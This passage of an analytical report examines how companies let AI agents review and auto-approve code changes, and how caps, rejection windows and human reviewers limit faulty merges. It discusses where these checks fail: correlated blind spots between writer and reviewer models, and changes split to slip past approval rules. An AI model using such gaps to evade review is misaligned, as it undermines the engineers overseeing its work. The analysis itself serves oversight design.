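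The direct evidence on approval by Intercom's system is a pilot of just over 100 changes, none of which Intercom reverted. Even if the true revert rate were 0.53%, a run of 100 changes would contain no reverts 59% of the time. Over the next four weeks, the system approved and released 497 more changes written by Claude, Anthropic's model, but Intercom gives no separate revert rate for them. Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. This is encouraging, but it reflects everything the company did to raise productivity over nine months.

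Intercom also argues that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. This is inevitable where every change needs human approval, and it doesn't show how many faults reviewers stop.

A better argument for Intercom's system is that it can read beyond the edited lines. Several agents examine each change for different concerns, such as safety or logic, and follow its effects into other parts of the codebase. When Intercom tried the system on old changes, it flagged a one-line edit to some text on a page. The engineers assumed this was a mistake, but the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Intercom doubts that any reviewer would have spotted this without having worked on the rule recently. One example can't establish a detection rate, but it shows a kind of fault for which AI has an advantage over a colleague who reads only the edited lines.

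Assembled built its system after the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code review each change separately. A third agent then applies a written policy, which excludes changes to authentication, billing and permissions, changes of 1,000 lines or more, and new architectural patterns. After the launch, Assembled merged 2.4 times as many changes as it had before it adopted coding agents.

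Wang calls this result observational and considers the period too short for conclusions about bugs, since users report them late. The mix of work also changed. Refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, grew 7.5-fold, and work on tests grew 3.4-fold. If engineers seldom revert such changes, a steady average revert rate of 0.8% could hide a rising rate for everything else.

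Assembled's engineers soon adapted to the policy by adding better descriptions and evidence of testing, and by splitting large changes into smaller ones that were more likely to qualify. Wang regards this as an improvement, and it probably does make the changes easier to read. But if an engineer splits a dangerous redesign into ten harmless-looking pieces, software may approve every piece without anyone considering the whole. Assembled does monitor each engineer's approval rate, partly to find people gaming the policy.

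North argues that a change shouldn't get lighter review just because it is small. A twelve-line database edit can lock a table with fifty million rows and take the service down, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. Rewind therefore grades a change by what its AI reviewers find. They report faults with a severity and a confidence, and an ordinary program, rather than a language model, turns those reports into a decision. The program also enforces a list of files that always need a human reviewer, and engineers checked this list separately for each codebase. Using an ordinary program makes decisions easy to explain afterwards, but a fault that no AI reviewer reports doesn't affect the grade.

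After an author responds to criticism, Rewind's system normally checks only whether the earlier faults are fixed, and rereads the whole change only if someone asks. This makes repeat reviews about ten times cheaper and avoids endless new objections, but the default check doesn't search for new faults that the correction may have introduced.

Rewind reports that when its system approves a change and a person also reviews it, the person agrees about 99% of the time. The company had required 90% before switching the system on. Neither figure means much without knowing how often people object to such changes. At Vercel, reviewers asked for a correction on only 0.9% of low-risk changes, so a program that approved every low-risk change without reading it would also have matched their decisions about 99% of the time. A better test would count how often the AI approves changes that people have correctly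 refused. Rewind's data also include many routine updates that only move a service to a new version of an internal library. The main review of those changes took place in the library.

Records with no failures are also limited evidence of safety. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io, a maker of messaging software, caused no production incidents. At the 0.2% incident rate in Meta's older data, 500 randomly chosen changes would have a 37% chance of causing no incidents. Companies whose trials go badly also have little reason to write about them.

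Cloudflare uses AI mainly to add a check on code changes. Up to seven specialised agents examine each merge request, which is GitLab's name for a pull request, and a coordinating agent removes duplicate and doubtful findings. The system approves a change that has a single ordinary warning but blocks a change that has a critical fault. Engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass", for example to release an urgent fix. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests, and engineers used the override 288 times.

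The 0.6% override rate is a share of all 48,095 requests, including those the AI never blocked, so it doesn't show that the AI's objections were nearly always right. Cloudflare doesn't give the number of blocked requests. Its agents produced about 7,400 critical findings, and if those were spread across 3,000 blocked requests, for example, the 288 overrides would be nearly 10% of blocks. Developers can also dismiss an objection without using the override, because the system treats a finding as resolved if they reply "won't fix".

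Cloudflare has by far the largest published sample of the four and is also the most cautious about replacing human reviewers. It says its system isn't a substitute for human review with the models available at the time. The agents often lack information about why engineers designed a system a certain way. They can detect that a change alters how other programs must communicate with a service, but can't check that all those programs have been updated. They also have trouble detecting faults that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

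The cost of an assessment roughly indicates how much checking each system does. An assessment costs about 5 cents at Vercel, 73 cents at Rewind, $1.19 at Cloudflare and $3.57 at Assembled. All are cheap compared with an engineer's time, so a company that wants more than a risk label has little financial reason to settle for one.

### The AI laboratories

Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus the company filed in October for a stock-market listing. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" the work. Montoro points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and doesn't give the share of Claude's code that goes into production without human edits.

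Estimates of how much more code engineers now produce differ widely. The prospectus puts code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* says that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of merged code. The two estimates cover different periods and may define output differently. More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says that Claude had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

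Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes Claude as the "primary creator and reviewer" of code. An internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of it, while engineers set the direction and own the final approval. The engineers probably don't read most of that code closely before approving it. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' changes. At the same speed, reading all the changes would now take 22.5 hours a day if each engineer contributes 45 times as much code, and four hours if each contributes eight times as much. Final approval could therefore mean agreeing to a plan, checking a summary of the AI's review, or reading only the most sensitive parts.

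Anthropic has published one figure for how well its AI reviewer finds faults. The company runs the reviewer on every code change before merging it. When engineers tried it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This figure is more informative than most of the measures other companies have published, because those bugs had passed every check in use at the time, but it doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic also lists monitoring of pull requests and automatic offline monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code among its safeguards.

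Google says human developers still review its AI-generated code, which makes up three quarters of its new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The AI share was 25% in October 2024. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. Neither figure measures the share of changes that a second person read before the merge. Steering can mean giving an agent instructions and correcting it along the way, which a person can do without reading the final code. The remaining 12% may also have been reviewed, because a change that needs no human help can still have a human reviewer.

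OpenAI has AI review every code change that its staff propose. The company says on its alignment blog that it can't assume code-writing systems are trustworthy or correct, so it trained a dedicated reviewer to check their work. The reviewer found more real faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code. OpenAI uses it alongside other safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes as it works. When the company released GPT-5 Codex in 2025, it advised customers to use the model as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*.

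*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk on OpenAI's AI code reviewer, reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. This suggests that the comments are useful, which matters because engineers soon ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. But the figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed, because developers react only to the comments they receive. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults, and the reviewer makes 25 comments, 20 of which each identify a different fault. Developers could react positively to 80% of the comments even though the reviewer missed 80 faults.

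The same gap affects a decision at Ona, a company that sells coding agents. Stark writes that engineers there accepted 88% of its review agent's feedback, which led the company to ask whether the agent could approve some changes outright. To judge that, Ona would need to know how often the agent fails to flag a faulty change, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

Trębacz also mentions that the models that write and review OpenAI's code are both part of Codex. The reviewing model may miss a mistake for the same reason the writing model made it. If the writing model is wrong about how gift cards combine with discounts, for instance, a reviewer with the same training may well be wrong in the same way. Assembled reduces this risk by pairing models from two companies, and Wang's team found that the two together catch bugs better than one alone.

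### What auditors require

Many software companies have to show auditors that they control changes to their products. SOC 2, which business customers often ask for, is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is its counterpart for AI systems. Auditors under these schemes take a sample of changes and ask the company to prove that it followed its stated procedure for each, but they don't usually look for bugs.

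Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes consistently, and to keep a record that auditors can check, but do not specifically require review by a colleague. This is a reasonable reading of SOC 2, whose change management criterion lists those steps without requiring a second engineer to read the code. Before Intercom expanded automatic approval, it worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that its process and records met SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several other frameworks.

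Vercel also believes that its records have improved. Under mandatory review, 52% of approvals came with no explanation, whereas each change now has a written assessment that quotes the code. This helps auditors see why a change merged. But the assessment explains only why the classifier considered the change low-risk, so even a detailed one does not show that anyone looked for faults in the change.

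Rewind interprets SOC 2 more strictly than Intercom does. Its compliance staff concluded that no AI should write, review and release a change without a human checkpoint, because SOC 2 calls for a separation of duties, meaning that no single party controls every step. Rewind's AI may review changes that a bot wrote, but a person must merge them and becomes accountable for the result. Intercom's 497 autonomous changes would seem to break Rewind's rule, although Intercom also holds the engineer who ships a change responsible for watching it in production. Both companies cite SOC 2, so it evidently allows either policy, and much depends on what a company promises and what its auditor accepts.

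A required click doesn't ensure that the person has read the code, but it does give the company someone to ask about the change. Rewind also requires human review for all changes to authentication, secrets and encryption, and it plans to examine the record of AI approvals every quarter. Before the launch, it wrote a risk assessment that listed thirteen ways the system could fail, from stolen credentials to a new model version with worse judgement, and rated the remaining risk of each as low or minimal.

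Vercel's argument is weaker for companies that handle payment cards, because the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires code review. Under requirement 6.2.3 of version 4.0.1, they must review custom software before release to find and correct possible vulnerabilities. The review may be manual, automated or both. If it is manual, someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, must do it, and management must approve the result before release. Under requirement 6.5.1, authorised parties must also give documented approval for each change. The company's assessor would have to judge whether software can count as an authorised party.

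Vercel is therefore right that even PCI DSS doesn't require a human to review every change. But the standard does require a search for vulnerabilities, so a consistent process that only sorts changes by risk isn't enough. Vercel still sends payment changes to people, much as Meta keeps financially audited code out of its automatic path. A company under PCI DSS could use an AI reviewer to look for security faults before release, but it couldn't defer that check until customers were already using the code.

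## What does a daily cap on machine-written changes achieve?

Adams and colleagues give only one reason for Meta's caps of 10 to 2,000 changes a day, which is to keep one runbook from flooding the merge queue. A daily cap also limits how many faulty changes go out before anyone notices a problem, can keep the flow within what reviewers can read, and determines how quickly a source builds a track record. A low cap helps limit damage and keep review manageable, but evidence of safety accumulates slowly.

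The table shows this for three caps, using illustrative numbers. The first two rows assume that 1% of changes are faulty, that a fault goes unnoticed for five days, and that a reviewer needs five minutes per change. The last row assumes instead that the source has run at its cap for 60 days without a production incident.

| | 10 a day | 100 a day | 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes released in five days | 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
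| Reading time per day | 50 minutes | 8.3 hours | 167 hours |
| Upper bound on the incident rate (95% confidence) | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |

### Limiting the damage

The number of faulty changes released is, on average, the cap times the fault rate times the detection lag. At the highest cap, that is 2,000 × 0.01 × 5 = 100. Halving the lag would reduce this number as much as halving the cap, without slowing the work down. Fifty changes with a 1% fault rate include an average of 0.5 faulty changes, and there is a 39% chance that at least one is faulty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39).

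A daily cap prevents faults only if someone notices one and stops the source. Suppose a runbook has to edit 6,000 files, one per change, and about 1% of its changes are faulty. At 2,000 changes a day, it finishes in three days, before anyone notices a fault, and produces about 60 faulty changes. At 10 a day, it would need 600 days, which gives engineers plenty of time to find a fault and correct the prompt. If nobody checks, it still produces about 60 faulty changes.

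Meta's highest cap, 2,000 changes a day from a single runbook, would probably stop a runaway surge but have no effect on an ordinary day. RACER, the company's coding agent, was merging about 3,000 changes a week from all its runbooks together, so a single runbook could seldom have reached 2,000 in a day.

The caps also apply to each runbook separately, so fifty runbooks with a cap of 10 each can still merge 500 changes a day. According to Adams and colleagues, codemods that use a language model have no daily cap.

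### Building a track record

Suppose a source's true incident rate is p. If its changes are independent, the chance that n of them cause no incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. A runbook that merges 10 changes a day for 60 days, the period Meta examines, has n = 600 and a bound of 0.5%. This is higher than the average of about 0.2% in Meta's older data, so 60 clean days at this cap can't show that the runbook's changes are as safe as ordinary ones. Showing that would take 1,500 clean changes, or 25 a day over the same period.

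A company could use the same arithmetic to decide how fast to raise a cap. Suppose it wants to release an average of no more than one incident-causing change during a five-day lag, even if the true rate is the highest one consistent with its record. Then the cap times 5 times 3/n can't exceed 1, so the cap can be at most n/15. After 60 clean days at 10 changes a day, the company could raise the cap to 40 a day. After another 60 clean days at 40, it could raise the cap to 160. If the cap keeps quadrupling after every 60 clean days, it passes 2,000 after 240 days. Meta does raise caps for runbooks with good records, but Adams and colleagues don't say by how much or how soon.

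The record may also overstate how safe a runbook would be without reviewers, because the runbook has to build at least some of that record while people are still reviewing its work. People had revised about 41% of the changes RACER was merging. If their revisions removed faults, the incident rate could rise once they stop. Meta's requirement of few human rejections reduces this risk, but a change that a reviewer accepts after asking for a correction may not count as a rejection.

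### Keeping the flow within what people can read

Reading 2,000 changes at five minutes each takes about 167 hours. That would fill an eight-hour day for 21 engineers, or take an hour each from 167. A team can set its cap from the time it has for review. Five engineers with an hour each can read 60 changes a day, so their automated sources should send them no more than 60 a day in total.

Adams and colleagues describe Meta's cap both as a limit on the changes that a source generates and as a limit on the changes that merge automatically. The difference matters because a cap on automatic merges wouldn't limit how many changes people have to review. If a runbook generates 2,000 changes and the automatic checks pass 60% of them, people still have to review the other 800.

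A daily cap also doesn't adjust to how many changes reviewers can read. If two of the five engineers go on holiday, the team can read only 36 changes a day, and the backlog grows by 24 a day until someone lowers the cap. A limit on the number of changes open at one time avoids this, because the source has to wait whenever reviewers fall behind.

Most of the limits published by toolmakers and open-source projects are of this kind. GitHub's *Dependabot options reference* and Renovate's *Configuration options* list the default limits for Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates to the outside packages a codebase uses. Google's Rosie, a tool that splits one very large edit into many small changes, also has a limit, as Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes*.

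Open-source projects have also begun to limit people, many of whom now submit code that an agent wrote. GitHub introduced a setting for this in June (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026) and in August let organisations apply one limit to all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, chose a limit of three. Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, has a formula for newcomers, which daniel-beck sets out in *MUST READ*.

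| Where | Limit | Exempt | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 5 open version updates | Security updates | Reviewers |
| Renovate | 10 open changes, and 2 new ones an hour | Security updates, from the limit of 10 | Test servers and reviewers |
| Rosie | A maximum number of open changes per large edit | None mentioned | Test servers |
| GitHub's setting | Chosen by the project, for each outside contributor | Drafts and trusted contributors | Reviewers and test servers |
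| WooCommerce | 3 open changes for each outside contributor | Some contributors with consistently good work | Reviewers |
| Jenkins | 1 plus the square root of the number already merged, rounded down | Established contributors | Reviewers |

Dependabot limits how many of its update proposals can be open at once to keep them "manageable and easy to review", according to GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests*. If each stays open for two days, a limit of five allows an average of 2.5 a day. If reviewers get busy and take ten days, the rate falls to one every two days without anyone changing a setting. Security updates are exempt, which is sensible because holding one back would leave a known vulnerability in place.

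Renovate's hourly limit is largely meant to reduce the load on test servers. Each merge can force every other open change to be brought up to date and retested. If 30 updates open at once and merge one by one, they need 465 test runs (30 + 29 + … + 1). With only ten open at a time, the same 30 updates need 255.

Google also limits Rosie to protect its shared test servers, and uses other measures to protect reviewers. Wright says better tools had made it easy for one engineer to burden reviewers across the company. Engineers therefore have to propose large edits to a committee, which occasionally replies that the cleanup isn't worth doing. For mechanical edits, the committee often sends every piece to one expert, whose software approves those that fit the expected pattern, so the expert reads only the rest. This lets Google merge thousands of such changes a day, but it would be harder to apply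 to an agent that solves each case differently.

For open-source volunteers, the problem is usually too many pull requests arriving at once. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that Kyverno, a policy software project for computer clusters, received 20 in 15 minutes. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, an agent's pull requests count towards the GitHub limit of the person using it.

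A low limit also lets a reviewer correct a mistake before the author repeats it. Jenkins asks newcomers to wait for a decision on their first change because reviewers might otherwise have to give the same feedback several times. The game engine project Godot says in its *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) that it restricts AI-written code partly because language models don't learn from such feedback. But an engineer who maintains a runbook can put the feedback into the prompt, so Jenkins's argument may apply even better to runbooks than to people. Ten changes are enough to reveal a common mistake, so there is little point in making the other 1,990 before someone corrects it.

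A limit on how many changes can be open at once offers little protection when software approves changes automatically. If each change merges ten minutes after it opens, a limit of five still allows 720 changes a day. A company that merges changes without waiting for human review therefore needs a rate limit, such as Meta's daily cap, to bound the damage.

### Where caps fail

A daily cap limits the number of changes, regardless of their consequences. The online shop's wrong totals came from a single twelve-line edit, so even a cap of one change a day would have let it through. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* reports that of 500,000 commits (saved sets of edits) to one of the company's codebases, 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. If an agent's changes followed the same pattern and it made 10 a day, the most its cap allowed,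 it would still make a change affecting more than 1,000 services about once every 33 days.

Uber limits how far a change can spread before it has been shown to work. When a critical change affects many services, software releases it to the least important ones first and moves on to more important ones only after enough releases have succeeded. This caution also causes delays. In a simulation of Uber's original settings, the second most critical group of services had to wait at least 40 hours, so the company adjusted the settings to clear every group within 24 hours. This kind of control directly limits the harm a bad change can do, but it depends on alarms, which the shop's wrong totals would not have set off.

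The arithmetic so far has also treated faults as independent, but changes made from one faulty prompt may all share its fault. Suppose that 1% of prompts are bad and that a bad prompt spoils every change. A runbook that makes 2,000 changes a day still releases an average of 100 faulty ones in five days, but that average combines a 99% chance of none with a 1% chance of 10,000. At 10 changes a day, the worst case over five days is 50. A low cap is most valuable in this situation because it limits the size of a disaster that is hidden in the average. Shared faults do have one advantage. Wright mentions that errors in Google's large edits fall into a few categories, so the responsible team can prepare a standard fix for each.

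A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when changes share faults. If a runbook works on one part of the codebase each day, and that day's ten changes all succeed or fail together, then 600 changes count as only 60 independent trials. The upper bound on the incident rate rises from 0.5% to about 5%.

Bundling also weakens a daily cap. If an agent puts ten edits into each change, a cap of 10 changes lets through 100 edits. Dependabot and Renovate both offer bundling as a feature, combining related updates into one pull request. This reduces notifications, but Renovate's *Noise Reduction* warns that a group is more likely to break the build and that the faulty update takes longer to find. If each update has a 2% chance of breaking something, a group of 20 has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰), and one bad update holds up the other 19. Wright similarly notes that the cause of a test failure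 is fairly easy to find in a change of 25 files and very hard to find in one of 10,000.

A limit on the size of each change prevents bundling but encourages splitting. At Assembled, engineers split large changes so that the pieces would qualify for automatic approval. Combining the size limit with a daily cap on the number of changes mostly prevents both workarounds. A cap of 10 changes, each under 1,000 lines, allows fewer than 10,000 lines a day however the agent divides the work.

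People can also get round a cap by using whatever it doesn't count. GitHub's setting ignores draft pull requests, and according to a comment on WooCommerce's announcement, the project extended its limit to drafts after some contributors abused them. GitHub acknowledges that a per-project limit doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of projects at once. At Meta, an engineer could in principle copy a runbook under a new name to get a second allowance, but the copy would first need a 60-day record of its own.

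Some projects restrict who may submit changes, or what kind. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes settings that let a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators, or turn them off altogether. Godot doesn't allow contributors with three or fewer merged changes to add features or reorganise much code without permission, though they can still fix bugs and write documentation. A rule like Godot's takes some account of a change's consequences, which a daily cap doesn't. But it would still have allowed the shop's crash fix, because that was a bug fix.

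There appears to be no published study of how a cap affects the number of faults, the quality of review or the time that good changes wait. Adams and colleagues don't compare runbooks with different caps. GitHub reports praise from maintainers, including one at AutoGPT, an AI agent project, who says the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub gives no figures from before and after the limit was introduced.

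Before-and-after figures could mislead because projects tend to adopt a limit when they are overwhelmed, and an unusual surge in changes often subsides without one. Meta's practice could also make low caps look more useful than they are. Meta raises the caps of runbooks with clean records, but some of those runbooks were just lucky, so their incident rates would tend to rise afterwards even if the higher caps did no harm. A fairer test would randomly assign different caps to runbooks with similar records, then have experts check a sample of the changes from each group for faults.

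## Does a delay before merge give people a real chance to reject a change?

Neither a daily cap nor Meta's rejection window requires anyone to look at a change. The cap limits how many changes a source can merge. The window gives people a chance to look at a bot's change, but the change merges unless someone objects in time.

### Lazy consensus

Open-source projects had a rule like this long before AI agents. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many volunteer software projects, calls it lazy consensus and describes it as "silence gives assent". In its example, a developer emails a bug fix to the project's mailing list and will add it to the codebase if nobody objects within three days.

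Apache usually waits 72 hours, which always includes a weekday. A fix posted on Friday evening therefore stays open until Monday evening. A 24-hour window opened then would close on Saturday, perhaps before anyone had returned to work.

Apache also restricts when projects can treat silence as approval, a practice called lazy consensus. A project that requires review before code goes in can't use it for code changes. According to *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), many projects use lazy consensus for routine decisions that are easy to reverse. The members have already agreed on a general approach, so nobody needs to ask permission for each step. These projects hold a vote on important decisions that aren't easy to reverse, such as a release.

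Meta's runbooks fit that description fairly well, since they do routine work from a prompt that engineers wrote in advance. The big difference is the audience. An Apache developer explains a patch to people who follow the project, and stays around to answer them. RACER, Meta's coding agent, merges far too many changes for anyone to follow like a mailing list. When a dozen attentive colleagues say nothing about one patch, they probably have no objection, but silence about one change among thousands is much weaker evidence that nobody objects.

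### How many faults a window can stop

To stop a faulty change, someone has to open it before the window closes, see the fault and then reject the change. The chance of stopping it is therefore a product:

P(stopped) = P(opened in time) × P(fault seen, if opened) × P(rejected, if seen)

Suppose someone opens 30% of faulty changes in time, sees the fault in 40% of those, and rejects 90% of the changes where they see it. The delay then stops 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108, or about 11%, of faulty changes. These numbers are illustrative, but they make it easy to compare possible improvements.

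| Case | Opened in time | Fault seen | Change rejected | Faulty changes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10.8% |
| Reviewers always act on a fault they see | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 12% |
| Reviewers see twice as many faults | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 21.6% |
| Someone opens every change | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36% |

The last row resembles approval before merge. If reviewers are equally careful in both cases, the window in the starting example stops less than a third as many faults as approval does. But required reviewers may be less careful. If they were clearing a queue and noticed only 12% of the faults, approval before merge would stop no more faults than the window.

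The relevant figure is the chance that a reviewer opens a faulty change, which could differ from the average for all changes. Reviewers who choose what to read by title might open dangerous changes more often. However, Meta's automatic checks have already picked out the changes that look dangerous and sent them to human reviewers, so those that reach the window mostly look harmless. The online shop's crash fix, with a title like "Handle empty basket", gives reviewers no reason to open it.

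Adding reviewers should help, but perhaps not by much. Three people who each have an independent 10.8% chance of stopping a fault would together stop 29% of faults (1 − 0.892³). But each may assume that another will look (the bystander effect). If this lowers each person's chance of opening the change from 0.3 to 0.1, the three together stop 10%, slightly fewer than one person reviewing alone.

Even a reviewer who opens a change and feels uneasy about it may not reject it. Under Apache's rules, one qualified voter can veto a code change, but the veto is invalid without a technical justification. Apache's voting scale includes −0.5 for someone who dislikes an idea but can't find a rational reason, and that vote isn't a veto. Requiring a reason makes sense when an objection blocks a colleague's work indefinitely. A rejection window could reasonably require less, because delaying a bot by another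 day does little harm. Adams and colleagues don't say whether a comment or a question pauses the countdown to merge at Meta. If it doesn't, a change could merge while the reviewer is still waiting for an answer.

### Will anyone open the change in time?

The available evidence on response times comes mainly from Meta's ordinary code review. The median wait in early 2021 was a few hours, but Meta found that waits at the 75th percentile were as much as a day longer. A 24-hour window would therefore have closed before review was complete on a substantial share of changes. A reviewer may have looked at some of these before the window closed, since Meta's measure adds up the waits from every round of review. The share reviewed within 24 hours has since fallen, but Adams and colleagues don't report by how much.

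Responses to a bot's automatically approved change are probably slower still, because nobody is waiting for the change and it will merge anyway, whereas a human author who can't merge has good reason to chase a reviewer. RACER has a mode for bulk edits that assigns reviewers, but the paper doesn't specify whether it chooses individuals or whole teams.

Assigning a change to a named person as well as a team can speed up review. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that the bystander effect was slowing reviews when an author assigned only a team. In a randomised trial at Meta with about 12,500 code authors in spring 2023, software also assigned one recommended person to such changes. Those changes spent 11.6% less time in review. The time people spent on each review did not change significantly, so there was no sign that reviewers were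 answering faster by reading less.

Naming individual reviewers can overload the ones everyone considers best. Rigby and colleagues also tested a recommender that tried to spread the work more evenly, with mixed results.

Reminders have a similar effect. In 2022 Meta described Nudgebot, which looked for changes that had waited unusually long and messaged the reviewers most likely to respond. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* describes a 28-day trial that compared about 15,000 developers with 16,000 others. Average time in review fell by 6.8%, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The share of changes that took more than three days to close fell by about 12%, and the time to a reviewer's first comment or action fell by 9.9%. The last figure matters most for a rejection window, because one response can be enough to stop a change. But the reminder would have to be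 sent early, before the change merged.

These gains are useful for a company of Meta's size, but they would raise the shop's 11% only slightly. Suppose a person who hasn't yet opened a change is equally likely to open it in each following hour. Cutting the average time to open it by 11.6% would then raise the chance that they open it within the window from 30% to 33%, and the share of faulty changes stopped from 10.8% to about 12%. Similarly, a new system at Meta for recommending reviewers chose much more accurately than the old one, but increased the number of changes reviewed within 24 hours by only 1.5%.

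A longer window appears to help more. On the same assumption, tripling its length raises the chance that a reviewer opens the change from 30% to 66% (1 − 0.7³) and the share of faults stopped to 24%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many people who ignore a change at first will keep ignoring it. Even an unlimited wait couldn't stop more than 36% of faults unless reviewers became better at seeing them or more willing to act on them.

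### Assigning an extra reviewer to risky changes

Meta has also tested a stronger intervention on changes that its risk score put in the riskiest 5%. Over five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 of these changes to the normal process or a new one. Under the new process, software assigned an extra reviewer, and a warning appeared if the change's author tried to merge without addressing the risk. The author could address it by getting approval from the extra reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a plan for a safe rollback, such as putting the new code behind a switch. The author could also bypass the warning by giving a reason.

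| Measure | Effect of the new process |
|---|---|
| Comments from reviewers | +6.2% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |
| Time reviewers spent actively reading | +1.0% |
| Time from submission to merge | +0.45% |
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |

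The last row shows a relative increase. If 20% of changes fell below the threshold under the normal process, for example, about 22% did under the new one. Paraspatki and colleagues caution that the score comes from a model, not from observed outcomes, so the figure isn't a count of faults prevented. Code authors also had a reason to lower the score, since a lower score spared them the extra approval. Some probably made their changes safer, while others may have split or reworded them in ways that lowered the score but left a fault in place.

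The increase in reading time is surprisingly small. If each change normally had two readers, a third who read for as long as each of them did would have added 50%. One explanation is that the extra reviewer would often have reviewed the change anyway. In historical data, the person the system ranked first had acted on the change about 41% of the time. Other assigned reviewers may have looked only briefly, or read in place of a colleague.

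The trial also suggests that extra scrutiny works mainly by influencing code authors. Reviewers didn't reject significantly more changes, but authors revised more and abandoned more. Paraspatki and colleagues think the reviewers' comments let authors decide for themselves to abandon a change. The warning may also have led some authors to reconsider, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of the extra reviewer.

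When a bot's change is in a rejection window, there is no human author to reconsider it. RACER can revise its work in response to comments, so a reviewer doesn't always need to reject a change to improve it. But someone still has to write the comment, and the merge has to wait for the revision. At Meta, a window that counted only formal rejections would miss the main way reviewers' concerns seem to affect code.

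Choosing the right reviewer helps a little more. Engineers complained that the extra reviewer often wasn't the best one, so the researchers built a recommender that gave more weight to recent, substantial work on the same code. In a second trial, on 5,372 changes in the riskiest 2.5%, the people it recommended wrote 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes than those the old system recommended. The tool also let people reassign the review and record why, such as the reviewer being unavailable. A system with a rejection window could use that record to pass a change to someone else instead of treating an absent reviewer's silence as consent.

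### Why waiting works for outside packages

Many software teams now wait before adopting new versions of outside packages, the ready-made components their code relies on. The delay can protect a team even if no one there opens the new code, although it looks like a chance to reject the change.

In September 2025 an attacker stole a maintainer's login on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and published malicious versions of more than a dozen widely used packages. The versions were available for about two hours before other people noticed and npm removed them, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. A team that waited three days before updating would not have received them.

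Most known attacks of this kind end quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, most of which a wait could have filtered out. In July 2026 it made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, except for security updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

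Some projects had chosen to wait before that. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. Of the general delays these projects set, 64% were for seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason. The researchers did not measure how many attacks the delay prevents and left that to later research.

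*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that teams that wait rely on others to install the new version first and suffer the harm. It proposes a queue for new releases at the registry instead, and *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) doubts that the figures from past attacks will hold once everybody waits. The value of waiting depends largely on who finds the malicious code. If victims find it, a universal three-day wait would delay the discovery by three days, but if security researchers and automated scanners find it by examining new releases, the wait works even when nobody installs them. GitHub expects researchers, scanners and maintainers to use the time, but acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant for months or a maintainer who sabotages their own package.

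### When a delay on internal code brings news

A package is public while a team waits to adopt it, so people outside the team can find its faults. An internal change in a rejection window hasn't merged, so no customer is using it, and usually nobody outside the company can read it. If no colleague opens the change and no further test runs, the company learns nothing about it during the window.

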